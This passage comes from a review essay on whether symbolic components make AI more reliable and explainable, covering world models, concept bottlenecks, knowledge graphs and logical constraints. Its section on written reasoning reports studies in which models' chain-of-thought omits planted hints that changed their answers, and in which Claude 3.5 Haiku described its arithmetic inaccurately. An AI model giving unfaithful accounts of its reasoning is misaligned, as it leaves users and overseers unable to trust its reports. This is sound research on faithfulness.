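where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the same search used predictions from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law.

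The comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a network given only positions has little means of inferring the mass. This doesn't explain the errors about distance, because the positions do reveal distance. Three of the five formulas left distance out altogether.

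The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits from their geometry, decades before Newton explained them. The missing law affects reliability only if someone asks the system to do something that needs it. Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Othello. When they retrained networks to reproduce the board, the networks often got the pieces wrong, but the boards they produced still had the right set of legal next moves.

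### Marcus and the illegal chess move

Marcus considers missing world models a deeper problem than failures on puzzles. His essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* opens with an AI-generated video of a chess game in which Black reaches across the table and slides one of White's pawns sideways. Marcus argued in a conversation with former world champion Garry Kasparov, reported in The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding*, that language models can repeat the rules of chess but have no real internal sense of what is happening on the board.

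The video is poor evidence about language models, because a different kind of system made it. Marcus's broader inference, that a model which makes illegal moves has no internal board, is also unreliable. The taxi model made illegal moves even though it had a map, and *MetaOthello* (2026) cites work that found representations of the board in networks trained on chess. But Marcus's title refers to *robust* models, and the taxi result supports him on robustness. A chess program that stores the board explicitly and checks each move against the rules never makes an illegal move, such as moving a pawn sideways.

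### Writing the world model down

*MetaOthello* distinguishes two meanings of "world model". In the studies above, the term means activations from which researchers can reconstruct the current situation. It can also mean a distinct component that predicts what an action will do. Engineers can write such a component by hand, as in a classical planner, where each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which become true after it.

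Suppose a robot and a key are in a hall, the office door is locked, and the goal is for the robot to be in the office.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up key | Robot in hall, key in hall | Robot has key, key not in hall |
| Unlock door | Robot in hall, robot has key, door locked | Door unlocked |
| Enter office | Robot in hall, door unlocked | Robot in office, robot not in hall |

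The planner can work backwards. Entering requires an unlocked door, unlocking it requires the key, and the robot can pick up the key right away, so the plan has three steps. If someone locks the door again after the second step, the planner receives the new state and adds another "unlock door". Two of the taxi models failed on this kind of detour. An engineer can read every fact that the system treats as true and see which precondition made each step necessary, though ordinary users may or may not benefit from this.

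A plan can follow perfectly from the table and still fail in the building, because the table omits conditions such as a jammed lock or a chair against the door. Nobody can list every condition that might matter, a difficulty AI researchers call the qualification problem. An engineer may also get an effect wrong. If the engineer leaves out "key not in hall", for example, the planner will record the key as being in two places.

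Writing such tables is slow, so in 2023 Lin Guan and colleagues proposed having a language model write the planning model for a planner to use. The language model can make the same mistakes as an engineer. If it leaves "door unlocked" out of the last row, the planner will send the robot into a locked door. A person can find this mistake by reading one line, and the correction will apply to every later plan, whereas nobody can fix a wrong turn by the taxi model by correcting a single line.

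### Guarantees that depend on a world model

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to use explicit world models for verification as well as planning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may provide an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of absolute proof. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every effect of the AI system that matters for the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

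The value of such a guarantee depends on how often reality departs from the model. If ε is the verified limit on violations when the world behaves as modeled, and δ is the probability that it doesn't, then

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

With a verified limit of 1 in 10,000 and a 1 percent chance (δ) that something outside the model happens, the overall limit is 1.01 percent. Improving the proof would barely change this figure. Engineers can lower δ by making the model allow for more possibilities, but then the verifier may be unable to prove anything useful. For example, if the model allows any lock to jam at any time, no plan is certain to get the robot into the office.

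The proposal therefore lets people inspect the assumptions but doesn't make them true. It is most convincing where people already have good models of what can happen, as they do for many machines, and least convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of strangers.

### Learned models that predict what happens next

A world model can be a separate component without being symbolic. In LeCun's design, a network takes a representation of the current situation and a possible action, and predicts a representation of the next situation. The system tries several sequences of actions in this learned model and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Nobody has to list the preconditions of each action, and the network can in principle learn about jammed locks from experience.

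Engineers can find out where the model is unreliable by comparing each prediction with what then happens. But the representation is a list of unlabeled numbers, so they would again need probes and interventions to learn the reasons for a prediction.

Beckmann and colleagues tested a related training method by comparing two taxi models of the same size, both trained on random walks. One also had to predict its own next internal state. With this added task, the share of streets they could recover from the model's activations rose from 81.9 to 94.8 percent, but success on the detour test rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent.

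## Experiments on explanations

An engineer can read a planner's table of actions, but needs probes and interventions to find out why a learned model made a prediction. This difference is the main argument that AI needs symbolic components to be explainable. The argument is partly right, but "explainable" covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others.

Suppose a bank's neural network turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the bank tells her that her income is too low. This explanation is plausible but not faithful, because her income did not produce the decision. A printout of every multiplication in the network would be faithful, but it would be useless to her. A loan officer who can overrule the network needs an explanation that helps him notice when the network is wrong.

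*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives three testable conditions for a faithful explanation. Changing a stated step should change the answer. The answer should come from the stated steps, not from an unstated cause. The explanation should include every critical cause, though it may leave out most of the internal computation.

### What a symbolic trace explains

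A rule-based system can produce a trace that lists each rule it applied and the facts it used. The trace is faithful because its steps are the computation that produced the decision. Suppose a bank has two rules: an income under $20,000 counts as low, and an applicant with a low income and no guarantor gets no loan. If an applicant is recorded as earning $18,000 and having no guarantor, the trace would show both steps. A loan officer who knows that she has a guarantor can correct that fact and run the rules again.

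According to Marra and colleagues, a hybrid system's symbolic explanations are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural network produced the symbols.

A trace can leave out a lot, as a misinformation detector in the survey by Delvecchio and colleagues shows. Its networks use a post's picture and text to estimate three probabilities: that someone manipulated the image, that the image and text don't match, and that the image comes from another context. A logical rule then labels the post fake if any of the three holds. The trace can show that a post was labeled fake because the image was manipulated, but not what in the image suggested manipulation. Nearly all the difficulty of the task is in making the estimates, which the trace doesn't explain. Similarly, Lean can confirm every step of AlphaProof's proofs, but Chiatti and colleagues note that AlphaProof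 cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma.

Symbol names can also mislead. NeSyFOLD, another system in the survey, derives rules from the units that become active in an image network, then names those units. If a unit named "beak" also responded to twigs, the rules would still seem sensible even though the name was inaccurate.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make more of the network's work readable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the usual design. One network takes a photograph of a bird and scores concepts that people have named, such as black wings or medium size. A second network predicts the species from these scores. If the first network misses the black wings, a user can correct that score, and the second network may then change its prediction.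 A radiologist could likewise tell such a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

The scores often carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. A "yes" for black wings leaves one bit of uncertainty about which species it is. But if the first network scores one species at 0.9 and the other at 0.8, the second network can tell them apart from the score alone. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

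$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

where y is the species, c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the score and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the same reason, a user can't read 0.8 as an 80 percent chance of black wings, a problem that *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes.

Training determines how easily leakage happens. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it occurs when developers use graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Checking that the concepts are accurate doesn't rule it out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to predict "male" and encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Such leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly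 harm performance.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, because people rarely manage to list every concept that matters. If the list for classifying animals omits scales, a model restricted to that list will classify reptiles poorly. In his tests on bird photographs, performance fell more in models that limited leakage when the list of concepts was short. He also shows that a leaky model can still respond well to corrections if developers train it to do so.

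This is a good defense of leaky models as accurate tools that users can correct, but a less convincing defense of their explanations. When a prediction depends on whether the value for "black wings" is 0.9 or 0.8, the words "black wings" don't explain the prediction. Developers who want the concepts to account fully for the final step may have to accept more mistakes.

### Models simple enough to read

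Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would make that model unnecessary, while one that doesn't match is wrong about some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also thought that developers often wrongly assume that readable models are less accurate, especially with data such as a person's age and number of past offenses.

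One reply is that explanations can simplify without being wrong in any way that matters. Barez and colleagues cite the philosopher Will Fleisher, who holds that an idealized account of what causes a model's behavior can be enough for real understanding, much as a physics textbook can ignore friction. Another reply is that readable models have more trouble with images and other raw data. Espinosa Zarlenga observes that concept models built without human labels still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

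Rudin's argument also supports symbols less directly than it seems to, because she asks for models that people can read. People can read a sum of five weighted numbers, which involves no logic, but few could follow a trace through ten thousand rules. Marra and colleagues call hybrids interpretable by design only when the symbolic reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols have the same meaning for people as they do in the system.

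### Written reasoning and planted hints

Reasoning models write out their steps in plain language, but these steps are sometimes demonstrably not the ones they followed, so the models are not as simple a solution as they seem. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough lookup, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, with more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added digit by digit and carried the one.

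Researchers can seldom examine internals this closely, so most experiments use planted hints. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent.

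In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using more than 40,000 runs. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, from 79.4 percent for a supposedly stolen answer key to 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained only 7 percent of the variation between models, so these results give no reason to expect scale alone to make written reasoning faithful.

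The exact rates are not very reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of a mention may explain the increase. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had reported 59 percent for the same model and 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The rate also depends on who or what judges the responses. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent from three automatic methods applied to the same responses.

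Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself because they think reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced such reasoning with three dots, some small models often changed their answers, so the written steps had mattered. They also sampled many responses to each question. With 16 samples, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more samples hardly increased the chance of a mention.

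The objection shows that written reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning everything else that influenced the answer. But a user normally reads one response, not the best of 16. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its responses would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. A hint that changes the answer is also surely a critical cause, so even a simplified explanation should include it.

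Such evidence also comes from work without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasoning to support each answer.

### Answers that credit what influenced them

Many users see only the final answer, which usually discloses less than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, Young found hints mentioned in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers from eleven leading models credited a user's suggestion when, and only when, it had made a difference.

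They asked each question once with the suggestion and four times without it. If the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion but at most once in the four runs without it, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as having no influence. This is a better test than comparing one run of each kind, because a model whose answers vary between runs may switch by chance. In every prompt, they asked the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on.

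| Model | Credits a suggestion that changed its answer | Credits a suggestion that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 68% | 10% |

GPT-5 mini's high score in the first column means little, because the model also credits nearly as many suggestions that did not affect its answer. The strongest models rarely followed a wrong suggestion, so the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is based on only 126 cases. Still, in about 90 percent of those cases, a user would not learn from the answer that the suggestion had changed it.

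The last row is the most relevant to the claim about symbols. For this experiment, Zhou, Sang and their co-authors had the small model answer questions with and without each piece of information, corrected only the line in each answer about what it had relied on, and trained the model on the corrected answers. Disclosure improved greatly without any symbolic component. But a version trained only on users' suggestions became worse at crediting information from tools, and even training on several kinds of source barely improved disclosure of notes in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

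Rerunning a model without a piece of information is itself a way to explain its answer, and it works on any model, however opaque. It shows whether that piece mattered but not how the model used it, and checking many pieces takes many runs.

Symbols can do more where a task can be stated formally. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method in which a language model translates a question into a program and an interpreter runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the system got from the translated question to the answer. But the language model still does the translating, and the method doesn't work for questions that nobody can turn into a program, such as whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere.

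### Claims of explainability and how researchers test them

Researchers often rely on explanations without checking that they are faithful. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning and found that 21.7 percent relied on it as a true account of the model's computation, either in their method or in their case for safety. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. A language model sorted the papers from excerpts, so these figures are approximate.

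Papers on hybrid systems tend to report task performance instead. Delvecchio and colleagues looked for explainable neurosymbolic methods for practical tasks and compared their performance with that of black-box systems. QA-NatVer, which builds a logical proof for or against a factual claim, was noticeably less accurate than its black-box competitor, and the misinformation detector scored a few points lower than its own. These scores show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for an explanation, but the explanation's value depends on whether it is faithful and whether it helps anyone.

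### Whether explanations improve decisions

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve its decisions. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experimental results. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Losses were more likely in decisions than in creative work, and more likely when the AI alone was better than the person alone.

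The analysis covers AI assistance in general, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. That effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose, for example, that an AI system is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no decisions, and a person either accepts its answer or chooses the opposite.

| What the person sees | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62% |
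| An explanation that only raises confidence | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| An explanation that exposes some errors | 90% | 40% | 84% |

In the second row, accuracy rises by 12 points, although the person has become worse at catching mistakes and the AI alone would have done better. Average accuracy alone would make this explanation look like a success, so researchers also need to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

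A plausible but unfaithful explanation could easily have the effect in the second row, and a faithful one might too. Zhou, Sang and colleagues warn that users may treat a line reporting no outside influence as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge, but they did not test how people respond to it. Scaraggi and colleagues propose symbols as a shared language between people and AI, but their conceptual framework and two worked cases do not include an experiment. A direct test would give two groups the same AI answers, one with a symbolic trace and the other with fluent text, and count how many wrong answers each group rejects.

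## Experiments with knowledge graphs and structured retrieval

A language model can look up a fact instead of relying on its weights, which avoids the guessing that Kalai and Vempala's theorem about birthdays describes. Developers can store the facts as ordinary documents or as a knowledge graph. Supporters of symbolic AI expect graphs to make answers more reliable, and several groups have tested this.

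### From a question to an answer

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (policy 301, sold by, Ana Ruiz). An ontology defines the kinds of things in the graph and the relations allowed between them. For example, it might require that the subject of "sold by" be a policy and the object an agent, and that nothing be both a policy and an agent.

Suppose someone at an insurance company asks which policies Ana Ruiz sold.

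| Step | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the entities | Match "Ana Ruiz" to one agent in the graph | Two agents share the name |
| Write a graph query | Ask for every policy joined to her by "sold by" | The model reverses the relation or leaves out a link |
| Run the query | The database returns policies 301 and 307 | The graph is incomplete or out of date |
| Phrase the result | "Ana Ruiz sold policies 301 and 307" | The model drops a policy or adds a detail |

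The database runs the query exactly, but the other steps usually depend on the language model. Even an exact result can mislead, because an empty one may mean either that Ruiz sold no policies or that nobody entered her sales. DeLong and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether a fact missing from a graph is false or just unrecorded.

Most retrieval systems search text rather than a knowledge graph. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software splits documents into passages and represents each passage as a vector. It then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's prompt. Nobody has to design an ontology, but the software usually returns a fixed number of passages. If Ruiz's sales are spread over 200 contracts, ten passages can't cover them all, while a graph query returns every match.

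### Business databases

In the most influential experiment, *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) put 43 questions to GPT-4 about insurance data stored in 13 tables. In one setup, GPT-4 received the table definitions and wrote queries in SQL, the standard language for such databases. In the other, it received an ontology and wrote graph queries. It answered 16.7 percent of the questions correctly with SQL and 54.2 percent with the graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, it answered none correctly with SQL and a little over a third with the graph.

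The graph contained no extra data, because software translated each graph query into SQL and ran it on the same tables. GPT-4 did better with the graph because it had an ontology, in which people had written down how the business concepts were related. The SQL setup had no equivalent. When asked for claim numbers, for example, GPT-4 picked the column Claim_Identifier instead of the correct one, company_claim_number. A sentence of explanation in the prompt might have prevented this. All three authors worked for data.world, whose product uses knowledge graphs.

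SQL is also a symbolic language, and Chiatti and colleagues treat a language model that queries a database as neurosymbolic. Both setups therefore had a symbolic component, so the experiment can't show whether one is necessary. It bears on whether symbolic components are useful, and more narrowly on whether an ontology is worth adding to a database.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the questions, 20 times each. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, a set of formal definitions of business quantities. With this layer, the language model chooses a quantity and how to break it down, and an ordinary program writes the SQL.

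| Setup | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, original tables | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer, original tables | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| SQL, three tables added | not tested | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, three tables added | not tested | 98.2% | 100% |

A language model designed the added tables, which joined some of the original ones in advance. They raised the accuracy of plain SQL by 20 to 26 points, and the semantic layer then added another 8 to 16. On this small test, tidier data helped more than the symbolic layer.

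Ganz and Perigaud say that the layer never silently returns wrong data, but it guarantees a correct query only if the model picks the right quantity and breakdown. In a preliminary run, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on about 13 percent of the questions that the layer covered. The layer's more convincing advantage is that it reports an error when a question is outside its definitions, whereas a model writing SQL may return a plausible wrong number.

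The definitions may not even need to be executable. Rumiantsau (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, found that adding a document of business definitions accounted for essentially all the significant variation in accuracy, while the choice between comparable models did not matter. If a model can get most of the benefit by reading such a document, the benefit comes from knowledge of the business, and no symbolic component has to apply that knowledge.

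### Using an ontology to check queries

An ontology can also catch mistakes in the queries a language model writes. In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) added a program that checks each of GPT-4's graph queries against the ontology before the query runs. If GPT-4 reversed "sold by", for example, the program would report that the query started the relation from an agent when it has to start from a policy. GPT-4 then rewrote the query. If the query still broke a rule after three attempts, the system answered "unknown". On the insurance questions, 72.55 percent of answers were right, 8 percent were "unknown" and 19.44 percent were wrong. Without the check, 45.8 percent were wrong.

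This is a large improvement, but Allemang and Sequeda chose the rules after studying GPT-4's errors on the same questions. About 30 percent of the problems that the program reported concerned internal identifiers in the output, not misused relations. They didn't measure how often the program rejected correct queries, or test whether GPT-4 would have done as well if they had just asked it to try again.

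Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured both. They illustrate the possible outcomes with an ontology in which only people have birth dates and no city is a person. If a model looks up Dublin's birth date to find out when the city was founded, the check catches the error. If the model correctly looks up Dublin's population, but the ontology mistakenly omits that relation, the check rejects a good query. If the model answers "Who founded Dublin?" with a list of people born there, every type fits and the wrong answer passes.

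In one experiment, seven recent language models answered 210 questions about UniProt, a database of proteins, with three attempts at each question. Checks based on UniProt's published ontology flagged 18.9 percent of wrong answers and 16.8 percent of right ones, hardly better than flagging answers at random. Because most answers were right, about five in six flags were false alarms. When the models retried the flagged answers, they corrected 28 wrong answers and changed 5 right ones to wrong. Telling a model which rule it had broken did not work detectably better than asking it to check its answer again.

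They also tried Allemang and Sequeda's eight rules, which together flagged 87.8 percent of wrong answers and 90.2 percent of right ones. So many right answers were flagged probably mainly because two of the rules forbid identifiers, and many correct answers in this test consisted of identifiers. The other six rules flagged 34.8 percent of wrong answers and 22.1 percent of right ones.

A language model acting as judge was better at finding errors. It flagged 40.3 percent of wrong answers and 16.2 percent of right ones. But retrying the flagged answers corrected only 40 and made 83 right ones wrong, so the neural check lowered overall accuracy.

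Part of the trouble is that published ontologies don't match their own data. The one for Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, leaves out four relations that the data uses at least 15,000 times each. Orzechowski and colleagues also derived an ontology for UniProt automatically by counting patterns in the data. Checks against it flagged 3.5 percent of right answers but only 8.2 percent of wrong ones. Better ontologies would reduce false alarms without solving the Dublin problem. In a sample of errors that the checks missed, most queries followed a wrong path through the graph or applied a wrong filter, and almost none broke a rule that a correct ontology could include.

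Putting an ontology in the prompt mainly helped weak models. With the derived ontology, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-31B rose from 15.7 to 52.7 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose only from 95.6 to 96.0 percent. Sonnet's score depended heavily on familiar names and question types. When the researchers replaced the names in Rhea with meaningless codes, its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 68.3 percent, much as planning scores fell when the actions had new names. Without an ontology in the prompt, Sonnet's queries produced exactly the expected answer for only 11.8 percent of 170 human-written questions about UniProt.

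### Graphs that a model extracts from documents

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes Microsoft's GraphRAG, which uses a language model to build the graph. Software splits the documents into passages, and the model extracts entities and relations from them. An algorithm groups closely connected entities into communities, and the system summarizes each one. To answer a question, the model judges which summaries are helpful and writes an answer from them. This suits questions that a few retrieved passages can't answer, such as what the main themes of a whole collection are. The graph mostly organizes text, and no step checks the answer against the graph.

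The original evaluation, *From Local to Global* (2024), found that GraphRAG's answers were substantially more comprehensive and diverse than those from ordinary text retrieval, though neither quality guarantees that an answer is true. GraphRAG also compared favorably with a method that summarized all the source text without a graph. When it used only its broadest summaries, its answers remained competitive and required a fraction of the tokens, so part of the graph's value lay in reducing token use, at least for people who ask many questions about the same documents.

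*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compares text retrieval with several graph methods under the same conditions, with a small Llama model writing the answers. The first two columns of results give F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, and the last two give accuracy. The unanswerable questions are part of MultiHop-RAG, and the correct response to them is that the documents don't contain enough information.

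| Method | Single facts (Natural Questions) | Several steps (HotpotQA) | Several documents (MultiHop-RAG) | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| HippoRAG2, where a graph guides the search for passages | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% | 85.7% |
| GraphRAG, detailed local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| GraphRAG, broad summaries | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% | 19.3% |
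| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| RAPTOR, layered summaries without an entity graph | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8% | 90.0% |

Text retrieval was best for single facts, while the better graph methods led by about three points on questions that combine several facts. RAPTOR achieved part of that gain without a graph of entities. The broad summaries did worst on questions the model should have declined, where reliability matters most. With them, the model answered about four in five of those questions.

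Triples alone did badly because the extraction was incomplete. Only about 65 percent of the correct answers appeared in the graph as entities. Even a perfect query can't return an entity that the model failed to extract, so this method moves the risk of misreading a document from answering to extraction.

Graphs can also bring in irrelevant text. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that graph methods found somewhat more of the needed evidence, but what they retrieved scored only 36.86 to 54.61 percent for relevance, compared with 62.87 percent for plain text retrieval. For example, a weak link in the graph might connect a question about the effects of climate change to passages on economic policy. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) recommends text retrieval for questions about separate facts and graphs for questions about how things connect.

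### Legal research tools

Courts have punished some lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Companies that sell legal research tools advertised retrieval as the solution, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and their Stanford colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and found that each hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. GPT-4 did worse, at 43 percent, according to *NeuroSymbolic AI for Legal AI-TRISM*, a position paper by Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues (2026).

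The study is good evidence that retrieval reduced false statements but did not eliminate them, at least in the products of 2024. A symbolic lookup could catch some of these errors by checking whether a cited case exists in a database. Someone or something would still have to read the case and interpret its meaning to judge whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

Tilwani and colleagues claim that structured reasoning cut hallucination from 75 percent to under 40 percent. They used 400 queries about contracts from CUAD, a public collection annotated by lawyers. The 75 percent is the rate for SaulLM-52B, a language model trained on legal text, and the lower figure is for RASOR, their own system, which retrieves passages and writes out reasons for choosing them. Contriever, a standard neural retriever, is a fairer baseline because they tested it with the same small Llama model as RASOR. Its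 hallucination rate was 58 to 65 percent.

The figure for RASOR is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. RASOR answered 52 percent of queries correctly with short passages and 64 percent with long ones. If all the remaining answers count as hallucinations, as the scoring seems to imply, the hallucination rates are 48 and 36 percent, and only one is under 40. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer in different words would count as an error.

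Tilwani and colleagues themselves describe RASOR as "purely neural". The improvement came from better neural retrieval and written reasons, and the knowledge graph and logical rules are only proposals for later versions. RASOR therefore does not support any of the three versions of the claim.

A knowledge graph can produce errors of its own. Under one proposed rule, if a case cites a statute and that statute cites a second one, the graph records that the case cites the second statute too. The judge may never have mentioned the second statute, so even a program that applied the rule perfectly would add false citations to a system meant to prevent them.

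### Lenat and Marcus's case for Cyc

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus propose something much more ambitious than a graph of facts. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining its conclusions, reasoning about other minds and weighing arguments for and against. They suggest giving AI explicit knowledge and rules of thumb that people have checked, and having a reasoning program deduce the consequences. Users could then inspect every step of the reasoning and trace the source of each piece of knowledge.

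Lenat and Marcus regard knowledge graphs as a compromise, fast but limited in what they can express. A triple easily records that Juliet loves Romeo. "Romeo believes that Juliet is dead" is harder to record, because what Romeo believes is itself a statement. Logic that can handle such sentences is usually too slow to reason with, but Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc, Lenat's project, found ways to make the reasoning fast enough. They want to combine Cyc with language models, so that the models suggest new knowledge for Cyc and Cyc rejects the models' false statements.

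The experiments with graphs therefore don't test this proposal directly. The paper doesn't test it either, since it offers an argument and a description of Cyc but no controlled comparison of a language model with and without Cyc. The problems with graphs would probably be worse for Cyc, because a language model would have to translate questions into a far richer logic and people would have to maintain many more rules.

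A store of knowledge like Cyc is slow to build and has to be updated as the world changes. Tilwani and colleagues, who favor legal knowledge graphs, concede that people can't update them by hand as fast as courts and legislatures change the law. They want language models to find the gaps and propose new triples, but this brings back the extraction errors. Writing an ontology, at least, has become cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each of Orzechowski and colleagues' ontologies for under a dollar, though their quality varied. Three that it wrote from the same summary of UniProt wrongly flagged 3.2, 6.6 and 24.3 percent of correct answers.

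Opponents can reply that a model doesn't need a graph if it can follow connections between documents by searching, reading the results and searching again. Han and colleagues tested a simple form of this, in which the model alternates between retrieving passages and reasoning about them. This generally improved both text and graph methods, and helped most on questions that require information from several documents. The graph methods usually stayed ahead on those questions, so repeated searching did not make the graph redundant. But the main tests used a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably search better. If text search with a stronger model matched the graph methods using a similar amount of computation, that would be evidence against the usefulness version for this kind of question.

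## Experiments with logical constraints on network outputs

An ontology can reject a language model's bad database query, but the model then has to write a better one. Developers can also apply logical rules directly to a network's outputs, either by training the network with a penalty for outputs that break a rule or by making such outputs impossible while the system runs. Marra and colleagues stress this difference because training may accept a small penalty for breaking a rule in exchange for better performance elsewhere.

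### One rule, applied in two ways

Suppose a network has to give a traffic light exactly one of three labels. It scores each label as a separate yes-or-no question and gives 0.6 to red, 0.3 to amber and 0.2 to green. If the three labels are independent, the one-label rule holds in three cases.

| Labels assigned | Calculation | Probability | Probability once the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.336 | 0.689 |
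| Amber only | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.197 |
| Green only | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.115 |
| All three cases | | 0.488 | 1 |

The network therefore satisfies the rule with probability 0.488. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turns this probability into a penalty called semantic loss, which here is −ln 0.488 = 0.717. Developers multiply the penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary training error. Scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would lower the penalty to 0.196, and so would scores of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, because it depends only on the probability that exactly one label is on, regardless of which label is correct.

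A constraint layer instead takes the same numbers, gives zero probability to every forbidden combination, such as red and green together, and divides the remaining three probabilities by 0.488, which produces the last column. No input can make this layer break the rule, but if the light is green, it still gives red the highest probability.

### Rules as a training penalty

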